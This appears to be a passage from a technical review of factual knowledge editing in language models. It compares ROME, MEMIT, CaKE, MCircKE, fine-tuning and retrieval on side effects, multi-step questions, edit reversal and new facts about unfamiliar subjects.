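Edits made one after another do more harm than a single batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which MEMIT took statements from a sample of 2,000 in CounterFact and inserted them into GPT-J one by one. The score on neighbouring subjects fell steadily, as it had with ROME. The model also forgot some of the facts from earlier edits, but just over a third as many with MEMIT as with ROME.

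A single edit can also damage a model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. ROME edits raised it from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL, and in extreme cases to over a million. It rose much less in newer models, from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5 7B.

CounterFact's neighbour score may miss damage to other facts about the edited subject, which are the facts most at risk. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained six small models on invented facts about 200 entities, so the researchers knew everything each model had learned. They then used ROME to change single facts. The edited models gave the new answer in at least 95% of cases and kept over 99% of the facts with the same relation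 and a different subject, but they kept only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject.

This is probably because ROME derives its key from the subject's name. A question about the same subject but a different relation produces a similar key, so it retrieves the new value too. Takahashi and colleagues found that the edit changed the layer's output 1.2 to 5 times as much for the edited subject as for other subjects.

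Edits to well-connected subjects did the most damage in the three models trained on a graph where, as in the real world, a few entities had many connections. Real language models are much larger and are trained on far more varied sentences, so the percentages may not apply to them. But anyone who corrects one fact about a famous person in a model should check its other facts about that person.

### Questions that need more than one fact

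A useful fact should also affect the conclusions that depend on it. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model gives the new country when asked directly, but still answers "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of the country of which he was a citizen.

The model must identify the country from its description and then recall its capital, without writing out the first step. Yao and colleagues found that early layers identify the country at the end of the phrase that describes it, middle layers carry it to the end of the question, and later layers look up its capital there. An edit confined to early layers might fail if the model needs the new fact in the second step, because by then the computation has passed the edited layers. Unedited models also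 fail many two-step questions even when they can answer both parts separately, so editing is not the only cause of these failures.

Yao and colleagues attempt a repair with CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing), which trains the model on exercises that need the new fact as an intermediate step. To avoid giving away the test answers, they use temporary descriptions in the exercises. For example, they state that Japan is coloured green, then ask for the capital of the green country.

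Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, propose another repair, MCircKE. They estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to a multi-step answer, select the few thousand that contribute most, and train LoRA adapters only on the components involved.

The table compares these repairs with ROME and ordinary LoRA training. Each cell gives the percentage of single facts the model got right after editing, followed by the percentage of multi-step questions it got right. The results for Llama come from Yao and colleagues, and the others come from Zhao and colleagues, who used a different version of the same benchmark.

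| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 / 12.5 | 52.5 / 23.2 | 86.8 / 17.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 52.9 / 25.6 | 47.6 / 9.8 | 66.0 / 27.6 |
| CaKE | 76.7 / 40.5 | 85.3 / 56.3 | 90.6 / 57.3 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 / 49.0 | 85.2 / 59.3 | Not tested |

Both repairs help a great deal, but every model in the table still gets over 40% of the multi-step questions wrong. MCircKE's advantage over CaKE may also be partly due to the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues find the connections by chaining together the original facts that the benchmark supplies with each edit, which gives the method some information about which chain of reasoning the new fact will belong to. Someone who corrects a fact in practice can't usually predict every question that will depend on it.

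### Whether the old fact is still there

The idea behind ROME is to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for that place using *causal tracing*. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer predicted the right answer, then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how much of that answer's probability came back.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), tested whether the layer where tracing locates a fact is also the best one to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and applied ROME at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there.

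ROME also achieved over 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. If an edit can change the answer from a layer that has little to do with the old fact, it probably doesn't need to replace that fact. It could instead produce a stronger signal for the new one.

Holmov and colleagues found more direct evidence for this. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a single *mask* that had to work for every edit. A mask is a list of positions in the edited matrix where the weights are set to zero. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 single edits and tested it on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they trained it on a batch of 1,000 edits and tested it on 1,000 different ones. Each mask zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of one layer's weights.

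An edit counted as reversed if the model again gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one. Across two methods and three models, the masks reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the test edits. Applying a mask during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

A model can prefer the old answer to the new one without giving the old answer. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the old answers an average probability of only 4.5%. By a stricter measure, the model's top choice returned to its pre-edit answer on 60% to 78% of the test facts. The mask might also have learned to favour some common answers, since the 3,000 training facts for ROME had only 236 distinct answers.

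Holmov and colleagues also examined what each layer added to the scores. After an edit, attention in later layers contributed much more than usual to the new answer, while the later MLP layers contributed about as much to the old answer as before. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. This agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have more than one path through the model. The edited matrix may no longer retrieve the old fact for that subject, but other layers can still supply it.

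The mask is a removal edit because it only sets weights to zero. It contained no information about the test facts, yet it brought back many of the old answers. This is some of the clearest evidence that a removal edit can recover stored facts, and is more direct than anything in the experiments on refusal. However, the researchers had created the obstacle themselves by inserting false facts into a model that already had other answers.

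### Unfamiliar subjects

Most of these tests change a fact about a subject that is already part of the model's knowledge. Hase and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and CounterFact replaces true statements about real people, places and products. An edit that places the Space Needle in a new city can rely on the rest of the model's knowledge about towers and cities. Missing knowledge, by contrast, often involves a name the model has no information about.

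Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the closest large test, using 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a set of questions and answers. GPT-J answered 26.4% of the questions correctly before editing and 96.7% after MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts, a gain of about 7,000 correct answers. The edited model answered 89.7% correctly when the questions were rephrased. None of the removal edits in this report improved factual recall by nearly as much.

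The editor had all 10,000 answers, and the model improved only on those questions. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before the edit and 26.6% after. The overall scores also don't separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, or missing knowledge from recall failures. MEMIT writes in the answer whether or not the model already had it stored.

Takahashi and colleagues instead tested edits that connected a known subject to an entity new to the model. These edits nearly always succeeded, so an unfamiliar answer is not a great obstacle to editing, at least when the answer is a single token and the model is small.

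Adding a fact about an unfamiliar subject could be harder in some ways. ROME can compute a key for any name, even an invented one such as Michael Batkin, because every name activates some neurons. But the keys of two unknown names might be so similar that an edit for one would affect the other. The penalty that preserves the model's representation of the subject would also have little to preserve. However, if the model has no knowledge of the subject, the edit can't damage other facts about it.

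Inserting one fact about a person also doesn't supply any others. If an edit makes the model describe Batkin as a tennis player, the model still has no information about where he was born. It may invent an answer, as GPT-2 XL did about Curie. In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name inhibits the model's refusal to answer, so an edit that makes a name seem familiar could stop the model from refusing questions about facts it still lacks.

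An inserted fact may also fail to appear in lists. An editor could insert the fact that the constellation representing a fox is Vulpecula, and E2B might then answer correctly when asked which constellation represents a fox. But ROME ties the new fact to a subject in the question, and a request for all 88 constellations doesn't mention a fox. Edits carry over poorly to reversed and multi-step questions, so there is little reason to expect Vulpecula to appear in the list.

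### What training needs

Training can teach a model about entirely new subjects. Models learned facts about the invented people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and the invented entities in Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, with no prior knowledge of either.

Training facts into a model takes repetition, though. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much less when each fact appeared 100 times in training than when it appeared 1,000 times. A developer who adds one document to a large collection shouldn't expect the model to learn every fact in it.

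Varied wording matters as well as repetition. Takahashi and colleagues gave each entity and each relation five different names, so that the same fact could appear in many forms. After training on a fifth of all these statements, their models answered over 99% of the full set correctly, including wordings they had never seen. The statements were artificial three-token sentences, much simpler than ordinary text, but the result shows that a model can carry a fact over to new wordings if it has seen enough alternatives.

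Llama 3 8B also did better with CaKE, which trains the model on exercises that use each fact. It answered 57.3% of multi-step questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 27.6% after ordinary LoRA training. A larger model seems to need such exercises less. Llama 3 70B reached 65.4% with CaKE and 53.2% with ordinary LoRA training. Training text for an absent fact should therefore ideally state the fact in both directions and include examples where it leads to another conclusion.

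An adapter can hold a large number of new facts. Continued pretraining resumes the original training on new text. It can change all the weights and suits a large body of documents better than a short list of corrections. Chen and colleagues point out that it takes much more time and computation than an edit and is hard to confine to particular facts.

Light training on a list of facts can be quick, but it can seriously damage the model. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the 10,000 counterfactuals took Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues about 29 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for MEMIT. The fine-tuned model preferred the new answer in 99.4% of cases, but its score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5% to 46.9%, and its writing became so repetitive that the researchers describe it as a complete failure of generation. On the 10,000 true facts from zsRE, fine-tuning scored 69.6%, compared with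 96.7% for MEMIT.

Training may also encourage the model to make up answers, for the same reason that an edit might. Each example of a new fact teaches the model to answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong or declined. If the model learns to answer such questions before it learns the facts, it could become more willing to guess about other obscure names. Training examples where the right response is "I don't know" might limit this.

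### Leaving the weights alone

In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt. The facts stay outside the model, so correcting one means changing a document, which can't damage the weights. Search-o1, for example, lets a reasoning model look things up while it works.

Retrieval works only if the search finds the right text and the model uses it properly. Yao and colleagues tested MeLLo, which stores edited facts in a separate memory and has the model look them up as it works through a question. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 16.1% of the multi-step questions correctly, slightly fewer than ROME. With the 70B model, it answered only 6.4% correctly. On another set of questions from the same benchmark, it scored 50.1% with the 8B model and 32.9% with the 70B model. A larger model shouldn't have more trouble reading a short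 fact, so the low scores may be due more to how the models followed MeLLo's procedure than to retrieval itself.

A model can also repeat errors from the text it retrieves. Gao and colleagues found that models sometimes follow made-up information in a prompt, and retrieved documents can contain similar errors. Chen and colleagues note that methods that keep new facts in an added memory need more storage, and more work to choose the right entry, as the number of edits grows.

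A loop can also interfere with retrieval. If it does, the model needs a removal edit or a repetition penalty as well as the retrieved text.

| Method | Source of the information | Answers it can improve | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal edit | The original weights and the prompt | Any that the removed behaviour was blocking, including ones the editor doesn't know | Harm to other tasks that use the same components; false answers where a refusal used to be |
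| Insertion edit | The editor, who must know each fact | The inserted facts and most rephrasings, but often not reversed or multi-step questions | Changes to other facts about the subject; growing damage over successive edits |
| Training | The training text | Facts the text repeats in varied forms, including facts about new subjects | Changes to unrelated facts; repetitive text after careless fine-tuning; higher cost for large collections |
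| Retrieval | Documents found when the user asks | Any for which the search finds the right text and the model uses it | Longer prompts and errors copied from documents, but no change to the weights |
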